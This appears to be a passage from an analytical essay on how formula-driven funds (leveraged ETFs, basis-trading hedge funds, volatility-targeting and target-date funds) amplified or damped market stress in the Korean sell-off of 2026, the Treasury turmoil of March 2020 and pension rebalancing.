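*Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (Murray and Sammon, 2026) puts leveraged funds' assets at over $100 billion, and S&P Global (2026) cites reports of close to $200 billion. In 2009, leveraged funds in the United States had $22 billion in assets. According to Bank of England (2026) market intelligence, retail investors are the main holders. The funds' shareholdings are still small compared with those of ordinary exchange-traded funds.

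Outsiders cannot see most of the funds' rebalancing trades directly, so nearly every published figure is calculated from assets and returns. Client deposits and withdrawals are easier to measure and can be large. *Tech-Focused Leveraged ETFs Reveal Market Recovery Bets* reported that during the tariff sell-off of April 2025, investors put $4.3 billion into SOXL, a triple-leveraged fund of semiconductor shares, over a month in which the fund fell 42%. Each new dollar buys three dollars of exposure, so the deposits financed nearly $13 billion of purchases, while rebalancing alone required the fund to sell on every day that prices fell.

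These clients were in effect overriding the fund's rule from outside. InvestmentNews' *Leveraged ETFs ride retail trading boom*, which reports research on the 2025 sell-off, describes investors as increasingly willing to trade against the market, but their confidence weakened near the bottom. Such buying may therefore run short when it is most needed.

In April 2026, by contrast, share prices soared and clients withdrew money. Morningstar measured withdrawals of $17.1 billion from leveraged share funds, including $15.1 billion from two triple-leveraged funds. Those two must have sold about $45 billion of exposure to pay their clients. JPMorgan estimated leveraged funds' rebalancing that month at $100 billion, according to AllMind's *Risky leveraged ETFs may have given the market a boost in April*. If that estimate ignores withdrawals, the funds' net purchases could have been little more than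 half that amount.

An estimate from AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, deserves more caution. AMRO puts US rebalancing at about $50 billion a day, four times the level of early 2026, and equates this with nearly 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures. That would imply futures trading of more than $3 trillion a day, well above their normal volume.

Central-bank research has also linked leveraged funds to a crash in silver, whose price fell about 30% in one day in late January 2026 after rising more than 50% earlier that month. BIS economists (2026) calculate a multiplier that, applied to the percentage fall in price, gives the share of the futures market that leveraged funds would have to sell. At a multiplier of 0.1, a 30% fall would require them to sell 3% of the market. The multiplier doubled over 2025. Exchanges also raised margins during the crash, so the funds were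 only one of several groups of forced sellers.

### Korea in 2026

The largest effects measured since 2018 come from South Korea. On 27 May 2026, sixteen leveraged and inverse funds began trading there, each tied to either Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix. Together the two companies make up about half of the country's main share index.

On 5 June, SK Hynix fell 9.9%. Leveraged products tied to it had 21.5 trillion won of assets worldwide, so the formula required them to sell about 4.3 trillion won of shares, or 36% of a normal day's trading. Zhao calculates that required trades averaged 22.4% of the stock's daily trading over the following weeks and peaked at 50.4%. The average loop gain was 0.51, enough to double any initial price move. In the United States, all but one of the single-stock groups that Zhao examined had loop gains between 0.03 and 0.10.

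To separate the funds' effect from real news, Zhao looked at how Korean shares responded to US market moves from before Seoul opened. News should change a price permanently. For Samsung and SK Hynix, about 75% of the first day's response had reversed by the next day's close. The comparison groups, including the same two companies before the launch, showed no such reversal. The overshoot was already in the price at the opening, hours before the funds traded, as one would expect if traders were buying or selling ahead of them.

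Client money didn't counteract the loop this time. Korean retail investors tended to buy after falls, but Zhao finds no significant link between the funds' daily flows and their returns. According to Zhao's model, the loop raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100% to 136.7% over nine weeks and cost the holders of its leveraged products 17.6% of their initial investment.

The paper is a preliminary draft about one short episode, and some of its estimates are uncertain. The two companies' daily volatility rose by 55% compared with a broad set of Korean shares, but by an imprecisely estimated 18% compared with other technology shares. The closing auction's share of the day's trading in the two stocks rose only from 7.3% to 9.8%, so much of the required rebalancing must have taken place elsewhere, for instance in futures or after hours.

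Korean regulators asked the funds to trade earlier and spread their orders over the day, which AMRO also favours. In Zhao's simulations, this increases volatility because overnight news already determines most of the order and traders can trade at the opening. Splitting the order between the opening and closing auctions works better and cuts holders' losses by almost half.

Hong Kong's regulator chose something much closer to a human override. Since July 2026, managers there may set the multiple each day at any level up to the advertised maximum, and the largest SK Hynix fund has changed its name from "double leveraged" to "at most double leveraged". If the multiple starts the day below the maximum, a manager who expects a crowded close can let it drift up after a fall and sell less than the old formula required. Zhao finds that this could weaken the loop if managers use it well under stress.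 However, holders' returns would no longer match the promised multiple.

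## The sale of US Treasuries in March 2020

In the second week of March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, investors around the world sold US Treasuries, the US government bonds that frightened investors normally buy. The Treasury market is about $20 trillion, far larger than the small market in which the volatility products of February 2018 held a few billion dollars.

Many investors own Treasuries because they can turn them into cash within a day, so they sell them when they suddenly need cash. According to *The Global Dash for Cash* (Barone, Chaboud and colleagues, 2023), some investors sold in March 2020 to repay clients who wanted their money back, some to meet margin calls, and others to build a reserve in case things got worse. Foreign central banks also sold, some to support their currencies and some to replace lost income from commodity exports.

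### From 6 to 27 March

A bond's yield rises when its price falls. From the start of the year to 9 March, the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell by 137 basis points as investors looked for safety. It then rose by 64 basis points in nine days (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021, *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve*), which means the price of a ten-year bond fell by about 6%. Share prices were falling too, so investors who held bonds to offset losses on shares lost money on both.

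Trading conditions had started to worsen a few days earlier. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade body of US mutual funds, tracked the gap between buying and selling prices (the bid-ask spread) for ten-year Treasuries other than the newest issue. ICI's *Policymakers Say Bond Mutual Funds Contributed Significantly to Treasury Market Stress but…* puts the normal spread at 1 to 4 basis points. The spread began to widen on 6 March, reached 29 basis points on 11 March and later passed 40. Order book depth was lowest on 12 or 13 March, depending on the bond, and Liberty Street Economics dates the peak in price impact to the same two days.

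The dealers who normally buy Treasuries from investors who need to sell quickly had little capacity to buy more. They already held a lot of Treasuries when the selling began, and the amount held outside the Federal Reserve had grown by more than 45% since the start of 2017.

On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve announced it would buy $500 billion of Treasuries. Yields kept rising for three more days. The Fed stepped up its purchases on 19 March, and on 23 March it said it would keep buying. By 27 March the ten-year yield had dropped from 1.20% to 0.67%, as Fleming reports, while spreads narrowed and depth began to recover. Over the first quarter the Fed bought about $1 trillion.

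### Who sold, and who did the counting

Foreign investors, mutual funds and hedge funds all sold heavily. Published estimates of their sales differ widely, and some come from groups that lobby for the sellers. The most neutral estimates are probably in *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021), a Federal Reserve paper based on national accounts and on the confidential reports that large hedge funds must file with their regulator.

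Marco Di Maggio, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that hedge funds were too small to have caused the disruption and that foreign investors were the more likely cause. Institutional Investor reported his figures. The Managed Funds Association, which lobbies for hedge funds, paid for the research, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Reject Central Banker Criticism on Volatility* (2020).

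| Sellers | Net sales | Period | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | up to $260 billion, including $147 billion by official bodies | March | Di Maggio, funded by the hedge funds' lobby |
| Foreign investors | nearly $420 billion | March | Federal Reserve figure cited by ICI |
| Foreign investors | $250 billion, including $178 billion by official bodies | First quarter | National accounts, in Banegas and colleagues |
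| Mutual funds | $266 billion | First quarter | National accounts, in Banegas and colleagues |
| Bond mutual funds | about $105 billion (a quarter of the $420 billion above) | March | ICI, the funds' trade body |
| Hedge funds | $173 billion | March | Confidential filings, in Banegas and colleagues |
| Relative-value hedge funds | $90 billion | March | Bank of England official's estimate; Di Maggio uses the same figure |

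The estimates roughly agree on foreign central banks and other official bodies, so most of the disagreement is over private foreign investors. Some of it may arise because a quarterly total subtracts anything that foreigners bought in January and February, when demand for Treasuries was strong. The rows also overlap. The national accounts count only US-based hedge funds as domestic, so an offshore fund's sales probably appear both under foreign investors and in the hedge fund filings. Neither point explains the whole gap between $260 billion and $420 billion. The Managed Funds Association's *Statement on March Treasury Market Volatility* (2020) gives a figure near the top of the range, "more than $400 billion".

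The Bank of England official's $90 billion figure covers only one family of hedge fund trades and dates from June 2020, more than a year before the Federal Reserve economists published their count of $173 billion. By that later count, hedge funds sold about two thirds as much as the $260 billion Di Maggio gives for foreigners, so comparing $90 billion with $260 billion understates their role. Hedge funds also sold a larger share of their holdings than most investors did: 17% over the quarter, compared with 4% for foreign official investors and 20% for mutual funds.

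The Investment Company Institute (ICI) uses a daily survey to defend the mutual funds. Bond funds were selling just $2 billion to $4 billion a day while the bid-ask spread jumped to 29 basis points. On 12 March they sold $11.6 billion, but the spread widened by just one more basis point. Even in their heaviest week, they made up only 5% of trading.

The timing is good evidence that bond mutual funds didn't start the trouble, but weaker evidence about whether they prolonged it. They sold $52 billion from 12 to 18 March, when yields were still climbing. Their 5% share of trading volume isn't strong evidence that their effect was small, since much of that volume is the same bonds passing between traders, while a net sale has to end with someone willing to keep the bond.

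### The cash-futures trade

Most of the hedge funds' sales came from the cash-futures basis trade, in which a fund buys Treasuries and sells futures contracts on them. Many asset managers prefer to buy futures rather than the bonds themselves, and their demand tends to make futures slightly too expensive relative to the bonds. The hedge fund can deliver its bonds when the contract ends, so it earns the price gap, less its borrowing costs, whichever way bond prices move.

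The gap between Treasury and futures prices is tiny, so the fund borrows nearly all the money for the trade. *Leverage and margin spirals in fixed income markets during the Covid-19 crisis* (Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko, 2020) gives the example of an investor who borrows $99 against $100 of Treasuries through a repo, a short-term loan secured by securities. If the futures exchange also requires $1 of margin, the fund has $2 of its own money supporting $100 of bonds, which is leverage of 50. A gap of 20 cents after costs is then a 10% return on the fund's money.

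If the futures rise by $3 and the bonds by only $2, the fund has lost $1 on paper, which it will recover if it can wait until delivery. But it must pay the exchange the $3 loss on the futures the same day, while the $2 gain on the bonds produces cash only if the lender advances more against them. Even then, the fund has to find about $1 in cash.

The exchange may also raise its margin requirement. In March 2020, margins on Treasury futures rose by 30% to 210% (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2024, *LTCM Redux?*). If the margin in the example doubles, the fund needs another $1, and the total cash it needs equals the capital it put into the trade.

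A fund without enough cash to meet a margin call has to close part of the trade by selling bonds and buying back futures. Both steps widen the price gap that caused the loss, so other funds in the same trade get margin calls too. A fund that only wanted to restore its leverage of 50 would have to sell about half its bonds, as with any other leverage target.

In work published on 2 April 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, concluded that a margin spiral of this kind had hit the Treasury market. They had to infer this from prices, margins and total futures positions. The later filings fit part of their account, as funds that were probably running the trade sold $148 billion of the $173 billion.

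The filings also help show why *Hedge Fund Activities Can Influence the U.S. Treasury Yield Curve* (Office of Financial Research, 2022) reports that March 2020 was not a sizable event in hedge funds' net positions, despite their large sales of Treasuries. In the figures of Banegas and colleagues, long positions in bonds and derivatives together fell by $252 billion and short positions by $174 billion, so the funds' net exposure to Treasury prices shrank by only $78 billion. But selling the bonds and closing the futures strained the market in different ways. Funds can close futures on an exchange, whereas many of the bonds probably went to dealers who had no room for more.

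Di Maggio also argues in the hedge funds' defense that the bonds they held traded at a premium to similar Treasuries, which suggests that their sales met plenty of demand. But those bonds still fell relative to futures, and that gap was what mattered for margin calls. Heavy foreign selling of bonds could have widened the gap. Foreigners may well have started the fall in bond prices and hedge funds then extended it, in which case the lobby and its critics are both partly right.

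### Why hedge funds with credit still sold

The average fund cut its long and short Treasury positions by about 20% in March 2020, but its repo borrowing hardly changed. The average loan got about three days longer, and lenders asked for slightly less collateral per dollar. Kruttli and colleagues found this in the confidential filings, which record each fund's month-end positions, cash, borrowing and risk estimates from 2013 to March 2020. The findings do not fit the textbook explanation for such a retreat, which is that lenders cut off the funds.

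An unchanged average could hide cutbacks by particular lenders. The typical fund borrows from four or five dealers at once, so the researchers compared loans from different dealers to the same fund in the same period to control for the fund's own demand for borrowing. The largest and most heavily regulated banks increased their lending by 11% to 13% relative to other dealers. Banks closer to their regulatory leverage limit didn't lend measurably less, and neither did banks whose corporate customers were suddenly drawing on their credit lines.

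The funds' own risk limits explain more. Many funds limit their value at risk, which in this data is the loss that a fund expects to exceed in only one month out of twenty. It averaged 4.7% of capital, but funds that traded Treasuries lost about 10% in March. A value-at-risk limit works much like a volatility target, because larger price swings raise the estimated loss and the fund has to shrink its positions to get back under the limit.

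The filings don't include the limits, so the researchers used each fund's average value at risk over the previous year as a stand-in. Funds whose value at risk was further above that average going into March sold more. An extra standard deviation of risk was associated with a cut in long-short Treasury positions that was 8% to 9% larger, or 12% larger among the biggest traders. Funds that usually took more risk kept more of their positions.

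Fear of withdrawals also contributed to the sales. Clients took out less than 2% of the funds' capital, and the median fund had at least 30 days' notice before it had to pay out the first 1%. But funds whose clients could leave sooner sold more, as did those with a history of unstable client money. The fear had some basis, since the funds that lost most in March had larger withdrawals over the next two quarters.

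By the end of the month, funds held 26% more free cash. Much of this increase looks like precaution, because a fund that sells only to pay its bills should end up with about the same amount of cash or less. Funds also reduced their harder-to-sell holdings, the opposite of what Long-Term Capital Management did in 1998. Advisers old enough to have lived through that collapse cut these holdings more than younger ones did.

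Cash-futures traders were the main exception to this easy credit. Relative to other funds, they had posted much more margin and increased their repo borrowing, apparently to pay the exchange. After allowing for size and leverage, they didn't cut their Treasury positions significantly more than other funds did, but more of their cuts were in the bonds themselves. Banegas and colleagues estimate that the traders' bond holdings shrank by 19% in March, compared with 3% at other funds, which mainly closed derivatives.

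These are correlations based on month-end snapshots, and the last snapshot came eight days after the Fed's announcement of 23 March. But daily futures data and the size of the funds' losses suggest that the funds sold during the turmoil, not afterwards. The filings would look the same whether a fund sold because a computer enforced its limit or because a nervous manager would have sold anyway.

### Volatility-targeting and risk-parity funds

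Funds with explicit volatility rules got much of the blame at the time. A risk-parity fund spreads its risk evenly across types of asset, which usually means borrowing to hold a lot of bonds, and it often has a volatility target for the whole portfolio. Schrimpf and colleagues cite market estimates of about $400 billion in risk-parity funds and another $300 billion in volatility-control funds, mostly for insurers that sell variable annuities. The asset manager Neuberger Berman, defending risk parity, counts only $120 billion in risk-parity funds.

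The ECB modelled a hypothetical fund that strictly follows a volatility target. The fund holds euro-area shares, government bonds and two kinds of corporate bonds, and adjusts its holdings daily to target annual volatility of 8%. In March 2020, it would have had to sell assets worth nearly 225% of its capital, cutting its exposure from about 300% of capital to 75% and leaving almost a quarter of its capital in cash. A fund with a fixed volatility target has to make a cut of this size when measured volatility quadruples. It would have sold government bonds too, because they had stopped offsetting losses on shares.

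Neuberger Berman did a similar exercise and got a very different answer. It assumed that all $120 billion belonged to one manager, that volatility doubled and that the manager halved every position in one day. The sales would have come to $6 billion of US shares and $9 billion of Treasuries, equal to 0.6% and 3%, respectively, of trading in the main futures contracts on 13 March.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that only a tenth of the bonds were Treasuries. If half of them were, and the funds cut their positions by three quarters as in the ECB's model, the same calculation with the $400 billion estimate of the funds' size gives $225 billion of Treasury sales, more than all hedge funds are thought to have sold. The inputs are so uncertain that the calculation can support either a negligible or a central role for these funds.

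Nobody has published a count of what risk-parity funds sold. Schrimpf and colleagues point to a fall in the number and total assets of these funds, but assets also fall when prices drop or clients leave. The ECB calls the funds' contribution "hard to quantify" and notes that managers may apply the rebalancing rule less strictly in practice.

Neuberger Berman complains that commentators blame risk parity whenever shares and bonds fall together, as they had in 2013, 2015 and 2018. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it makes a good point about timing. These funds respond only after measured volatility rises, and large managers spread their trades over several days. The ECB calculated that measured volatility stayed below the 8% target until mid-March for everything except shares, while bid-ask spreads on Treasuries had started to widen on 6 March. Volatility rules are therefore unlikely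 to have started the fall, though they may have made it worse.

### How much of the selling was automatic?

Most of the best-documented sales resulted from human decisions. Central bank officials chose to raise dollars, some for payments that were due and others as a precaution. Mutual fund managers had to repay clients who had chosen to withdraw their money. Funds that keep fixed portfolio weights also sold bonds to buy shares, following a rule that supported the stock market but put pressure on the bond market.

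Margin calls forced some hedge funds to raise cash immediately, but not necessarily to sell Treasuries, since a fund could use its reserves or borrow more. The funds' own risk limits are partly automatic and partly discretionary. Only the volatility-targeting funds clearly sold by formula, but nobody has measured their sales.

Investors can sell out of caution without panicking. The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, models this in *OFR Models One Theory on the Cause of March 2020's Treasury Market Fragility* (2023). In the model, some investors buy Treasuries for safety and others hold them as a source of cash. Dealers with limited capacity act as intermediaries between the two groups.

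For example, suppose a bond is worth 100 to anyone who can keep it, and an investor who holds it has an even chance of needing cash tomorrow. If nobody else sells early, the investor can sell it for 99 today or tomorrow. Waiting is worth 99.5 on average, so the investor waits.

Now suppose that everyone else sells today. The price drops to 98, dealers reach the limit of what they can hold, and tomorrow's price will be 94. Waiting is worth only 97, the average of 94 and 100, so the investor sells at 98. Each investor responds sensibly to the others, but together they cause the low price they feared. Buyers seeking safety can even set off the run, since their purchases give everyone else a good chance to sell today.

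In the model, a central bank can stop early selling before it buys anything. If it credibly promises to pay 98 tomorrow, waiting is worth 99 and nobody has a reason to sell early.

The events of March 2020 only partly fit this explanation. Yields kept rising for three days after the Federal Reserve announced $500 billion of Treasury purchases on 15 March, and Vissing-Jorgensen finds that actual purchases lowered yields more than announcements did. She argues that the promise to buy did not change the sellers' need for cash. A mutual fund that has to pay its clients now can't wait for a better price. Investors may also have thought $500 billion was too little, so the delay doesn't rule out a run among investors who could have waited to sell.

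### One fund's veto and the Fed's purchases

A hedge fund's managers could have overridden their own risk limit for a few weeks. The fifty funds with the largest Treasury positions held 85% of all hedge funds' Treasuries. If they sold in proportion to their holdings, each sold about $3 billion on average. If one fund of that average size had refused to sell, total hedge fund sales would have fallen by less than 2%, and the Fed eventually bought more than 300 times what such a fund sold.

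The choice mattered more to the fund's own clients. Kruttli and colleagues find that funds that sold more in March earned significantly less afterwards, so on average holding on would have earned more. But a manager who waived the limit on 12 March, three days before the Fed announced its purchases, was betting on a recovery. A cash-futures trader also needed money to pay the exchange, which would otherwise have closed the position. Managers with spare cash were the most likely to use an override well, and many of them were raising more cash.

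The Fed's purchases made each sale less damaging without changing the funds' limits or the exchange's margins. Its loans to dealers had helped less. The Fed had offered plenty of repo funding, but dealers took relatively little of it. Schrimpf and colleagues think direct purchases worked better because dealers lacked room to hold more bonds rather than money to buy them. They also warn that ample central bank funding may encourage the leverage that later makes a rescue necessary.

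Hedge funds sold another $167 billion of Treasuries from April to December 2020, almost as much as in March, but over nine months and in a market that was working again. By the end of the year they held $793 billion, down from $1.1 trillion in February.

Treasury bid-ask spreads widened after the tariff announcement of April 2025, but much less than in March 2020 and somewhat less than during the US regional bank failures of March 2023, according to Liberty Street Economics. In 2025, unlike in 2020, officials could remove the cause of the alarm by postponing most of the tariffs. Spreads don't show who was selling or whether hedge funds kept their cash-futures trades.

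## Fixed-weight funds that bought shares in March 2020

When the stock market dropped in March 2020, retirement funds that keep a set percentage of their money in shares sold bonds and bought shares to restore that percentage. These purchases are the strongest counter-example to the claim that automated trading amplifies market stress.

In the United States, most of this money is in target-date funds. Savers pick the fund for the year they expect to retire, and it holds a mix of share and bond funds suited to their age. The portion in shares is typically about 90% until 25 years before the target date, then declines gradually to about 40% ten years after it. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 let employers make these funds the default in workplace retirement plans. Their assets grew from $109 billion at the end of 2006 to $1.8 trillion at the end of 2021, when similar trusts for large employers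 held another $1.4 trillion.

### What the rule requires and what the funds did

Because bond prices can move as well as share prices, the fixed-weight formula here uses the gap between their returns. A fund with a target fraction S in shares must trade S(1 − S) times this gap, as a proportion of its assets. After shares fall 10% relative to bonds, a fund with a 50% target buys shares worth 2.5% of its assets, while a young saver's fund with a 90% target buys only 0.9%. Most of the buying therefore comes from the funds of people near retirement.

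Parker, Schoar and Sun (2020), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, checked whether the funds trade this way. They measured rebalancing by taking the changes in each fund's quarterly holdings from 2008 to 2018 and subtracting those caused by market prices and by savers' deposits and withdrawals. For a fund with a 65% target, the formula gives a trade of 2.3% of assets when the gap is 10%, and the median fund traded 2.3%.

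On average, however, the funds made only 44% of the predicted share trades in the month of the price move, 70% by the end of the next month and 83% a month after that. Vanguard's funds, which hold index funds, rebalance daily, while Fidelity's managers have more discretion and let the share percentage drift. In a three-week crisis, the slower funds do much of their buying after the worst is over.

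To see how target-date funds affect the flow of other investors' money, Parker and colleagues compared share funds that target-date funds own heavily with those they own lightly. Mutual fund investors tend to chase returns. When shares beat bonds by 10% in a month, the average share fund receives new money worth 0.4% to 0.8% of its size, and when shares do badly, investors withdraw money. A share fund's swings were more than 20% smaller when target-date funds owned a tenth of the fund. Across the industry, target-date funds offset about a fifth of the trend-chasing.

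The researchers then did the same for individual shares. When the stock market beat bonds by 1%, companies whose target-date ownership was 0.7 percentage points higher returned 2.8 basis points less than their usual risk would predict. After a 10% fall, the same companies would do about 28 basis points better than predicted. The pattern did not appear in data from 1987 to 2005, before the funds were large, which makes it less likely that these companies were steadier to begin with. The statistical evidence was weak in a further test of companies that had joined the S&P 500.

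### The pandemic

Shares fell 9.7% relative to bonds in February 2020 and another 12.7% in March. Parker and Sun (2023), in *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, repeated the comparison between share funds with low and high target-date ownership for 2019 to 2022. In March 2020, investors withdrew 4.2% of assets from the low-ownership funds and 2.9% from the high-ownership funds. Parker and Sun estimate that over the first two months of the crisis, target-date funds offset about 38% of the outflow from the share funds they owned, and 19% of the outflow from all US share funds.

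They also estimate that the funds kept the average share price 2.1% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is about a tenth of the market's fall. Target-date funds indirectly owned 1.3% of the average company, and each percentage point of ownership reduced a share's response to the market's move by 0.051 in the same month and 0.027 in the next, a total of 0.078. Multiplying 0.078 by 1.3 and by the market's 21% fall gives 2.1%.

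This figure is less certain than the one for withdrawals. It comes from comparing shares with one another, which can show that one company fell less than another but not that the whole market fell less. Other investors with fixed weights probably own the same companies, so the estimate for target-date funds may include the effect of those investors' purchases too. When Parker and Sun measured each company's normal risk over more recent years, the same-month effect became statistically insignificant, although they argue that the funds had already influenced the recent data. By their coefficients, about a fifth of the support would not have come until April. Parker and colleagues had earlier judged the effect on the whole market too small to detect.

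The evidence that the funds kept buying is much firmer. That buying depended on people not overriding the rule. Savers could have moved their money out and managers could have suspended the purchases, but neither group did so enough to cancel the rebalancing. Many savers had probably not checked their accounts. In 2008 the same rule hardly mattered, because target-date funds then held at most 0.2% of the assets in US share funds, compared with at least 5% just before the pandemic.

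Inattention can also hurt savers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Investing for the Long Run*, Massa, Moussawi and Simonov found that companies running target-date funds, most of which fill them with their own share and bond funds, steered target-date money into sister funds that other clients were leaving, and into expensive or poorly performing ones. In a hypothetical calculation, they estimated that a saver who stays 50 years would lose 21% of the cumulative return. Other retirement scholars attacked the study, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Retirement Scholars Rip Study Finding Target Date Funds 'Exploit' Investors* (2021).

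If Massa and colleagues are right, some of the steadier funding that looks like rebalancing may come from managers choosing to support their firm's other funds. That would still spare those funds from selling in a falling market, but the benefit would come from the managers' discretion, at savers' expense, and not from the rebalancing rule. I doubt this explains most of the effect.

Favouritism does not explain why managers traded most in funds with a 50% target and least in funds with a 90% target.

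### The bonds that paid for the shares

After March's gap of 12.7%, a fund with a 65% target had to move 2.9% of its assets from bonds to shares, or $29 billion for every $1 trillion in such funds. Target-date funds mostly own bond mutual funds rather than individual bonds, so they sell bonds by withdrawing money from those mutual funds, which in March were already selling Treasuries to repay other clients.

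The size of the rebalancing trade depends on the gap between share and bond returns, so it shrinks if bonds are falling too. If shares fall 10% and bonds hold their value, a 60/40 fund sells bonds worth 2.4% of its assets. If bonds also fall 6%, roughly what ten-year Treasuries lost in nine days in March 2020, it sells a little under 1%.

Parker and colleagues found no effect of the rebalancing on bond prices from 2008 to 2018, even though money moved in and out of bond funds as predicted. They think cash reserves and derivatives absorbed much of the pressure. In Parker and Sun's pandemic data, the withdrawals from corporate bond funds came mainly a month after share prices moved. For the March crash, that means April, when the Federal Reserve was already buying Treasuries on a huge scale.

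The delay makes it unlikely that target-date funds did much to cause the breakdown in mid-March, but they may still have contributed. The first study ends before the pandemic, and the price tests in the second cover only shares. Funds that rebalance daily would have been selling bonds, or derivatives on them, in the week when dealers had no room to take on more. Which of the two they sold may have mattered, because hedge funds in the cash-futures trade were losing money as futures became expensive relative to bonds. Selling futures would have narrowed that gap, while selling bonds would have widened it.

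In the same way, rebalancing across countries can steady the market that fell furthest but unsettle those that fell less. When US shares fall further than foreign ones, a fund with set weights in both sells foreign shares to buy American ones. Parker (2026), in *Discussion of “The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing”*, cites research by Andonov, Eiling and Xu, who found that foreign shares with more target-date fund ownership move more closely with the US market and less closely with their home markets.

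### Why a stabilising trade can be expensive

Buying shares during a fall adds to losses if the fall continues. Suppose shares drop 30% and then another 30%, while bonds hold their value. A 60/40 investor who never rebalances loses 30.6% of the portfolio, and one who rebalances after the first drop loses 32.8%. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, notes in a post for CFA Institute that rebalancing by rule can deepen losses in this way. If shares instead recover fully after the first drop, the rebalancer finishes ahead. On a portfolio that started at 100, the rebalancer's 49.2 of shares grows to 70.3, which with 32.8 of bonds makes 103.1, against 100 for the investor who did nothing.

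Rebalancing has a second cost because many funds trade in the same direction at the same time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025) tried to measure this cost for US pension and retirement money as a whole. They couldn't observe most funds' trades, so they simulated 60/40 portfolios with daily prices from 1997 to 2023 and recorded how far each had drifted from its target.

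Some of the simulated portfolios followed a calendar rule and rebalanced on the last business day of each month. Others followed a threshold rule and rebalanced whenever the percentage held in shares drifted from 60% by more than a set limit, with limits of up to 2.5 percentage points. The researchers found that the drift on one day predicted returns on the next, after allowing for market trends, volatility and economic news. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation overweight in shares, along with the estimated yearly cost and benefit of each rule.

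| | Threshold rule | Calendar rule, last week of month |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, next day | −16 basis points | −17 basis points |
| Treasuries, next day | +4 basis points | +2 basis points |
| Effect largest after | 4 days | 2 days |
| Yearly cost to the fund | about 15 basis points | about 5 basis points |
| Yearly benefit over never rebalancing | about 18 basis points | about 10 basis points |

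When shares are underweight, as after a crash, fixed-weight funds buy shares and sell bonds, which pushes share prices up and bond prices down. The price changes mostly reversed within two weeks, which suggests that the trades reflected little new information about what shares or bonds were worth.

The calendar cost is calculated for a fund that trades about 1% of its assets each month at a price about 0.39% worse than it would otherwise get. Twelve such trades cost 4.7 basis points a year. For the threshold rule, the researchers also tried a more cautious assumption, which gave 11 basis points. The average of that and the calendar figure is about 8 basis points, or $16 billion a year on $20 trillion of retirement assets. This is nearly $200 a year for each US household with retirement savings.

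Parker finds the price effect credible but the evidence indirect. Harvey and colleagues chose the 2.5-point limit and the last week of the month partly by looking at which versions predicted returns best, so the statistical tests somewhat overstate the strength of their results. Other checks support their reading. The signals did not predict returns between 1961 and 1997, when fewer funds rebalanced. They also did not predict how growth shares performed relative to value shares, a split for which few funds set targets. In records of actual trades from 1999 to 2011, pension funds sold shares after the simulated portfolios became overweight and bought after they became underweight.

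### Traders who act first

Anyone can compute these signals, so a trader can buy shares before the pension funds do and sell to them a few days later. Harvey and colleagues tested a simple version of this strategy with share and Treasury futures. It earned 10.2% a year with less than half the volatility of the stock market. Returns averaged 18% a year when market liquidity was poor and under 4% when it was good. The strategy was still profitable, though less so, when they left out the worst of the 2008–09 crisis and March 2020.

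Some firms appear to make a lot of money from such trades. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium made about $3.7 billion in June 2026. The report covered several kinds of rebalancing, including changes to share indexes, so it is unknown how much of the money came from pension funds.

Front-running a fixed-weight fund makes the fund's order smaller, whereas front-running the volatility funds of February 2018 made their orders larger. Suppose shares have fallen from 100 to 90 and a 60/40 fund is due to buy 2.4 per 100 of assets. Traders who expect this buy first and push the price up to 92. The fund now needs to buy only 1.92, because the shares it already owns have partly recovered. The market gets support sooner, but the fund's savers pay 92 for the new shares instead of 90.

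Predictability is therefore much more of a problem for savers than for the stability of share prices. Parker and Sun found that a trader who did the opposite of target-date funds in the shares they own most heavily would have lost about 30% over the four pandemic years. This is consistent with the profitable trade that Harvey and colleagues found, because theirs was in the whole market over a few days, whereas Parker and Sun's trader took positions in individual companies for a month at a time.

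A fund can avoid most of the cost by rebalancing on less predictable days. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, a fund that rebalanced on a random day each month paid 0.6 basis points a year instead of about 5. But its returns typically differed from its benchmark's by about 0.35 percentage points a year, which managers with a strict mandate may not accept. Funds that need cash for pensions at the end of the month have even less freedom to choose when they rebalance.

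Parker thinks the larger mistake is the fixed target, because the right percentage in shares should depend on conditions such as volatility and how cheap shares are. Adjusting for these two conditions can have opposite effects on market stability. A fund that holds more shares when they are cheap buys even more in a crash, but one that holds fewer when volatility rises may stop buying, or start to sell like the volatility-targeting funds.

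### Norway's fund and the committee's discretion

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is one of the largest investors with a rule of this kind. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, aims for roughly 70% shares and 30% bonds, and at the end of 2023 the fund held slightly more than 1% of the US stock market. Harvey and colleagues say it uses a threshold rule, and they cite guidance from Norges and Vanguard in support of a band of around two percentage points. With a band of exactly two points, a 70/30 fund would buy shares after they had fallen about 9% relative to bonds.

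The fund also has a limit of 1.25% on how far its returns should deviate from its benchmark, several times the 0.35 points that random timing costs a 60/40 fund. In principle, its managers could vary when they buy without breaching the limit. None of these figures shows how they traded in 2008–09 or in 2020, or whether officials delayed a purchase.

American pension funds show more clearly how much discretion people use. In June 2024, Harvey and colleagues discussed their results with senior executives of 16 pension funds that together managed about $2 trillion. All 16 funds rebalanced by calendar or threshold, and many already knew that others traded ahead of them. One executive said it was easier to ask the fund's own trading desk to exploit the pattern than to persuade the investment committee to change the policy. Many funds also leave rebalancing to outside managers, who follow standard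 procedures and have little freedom to choose when to trade.

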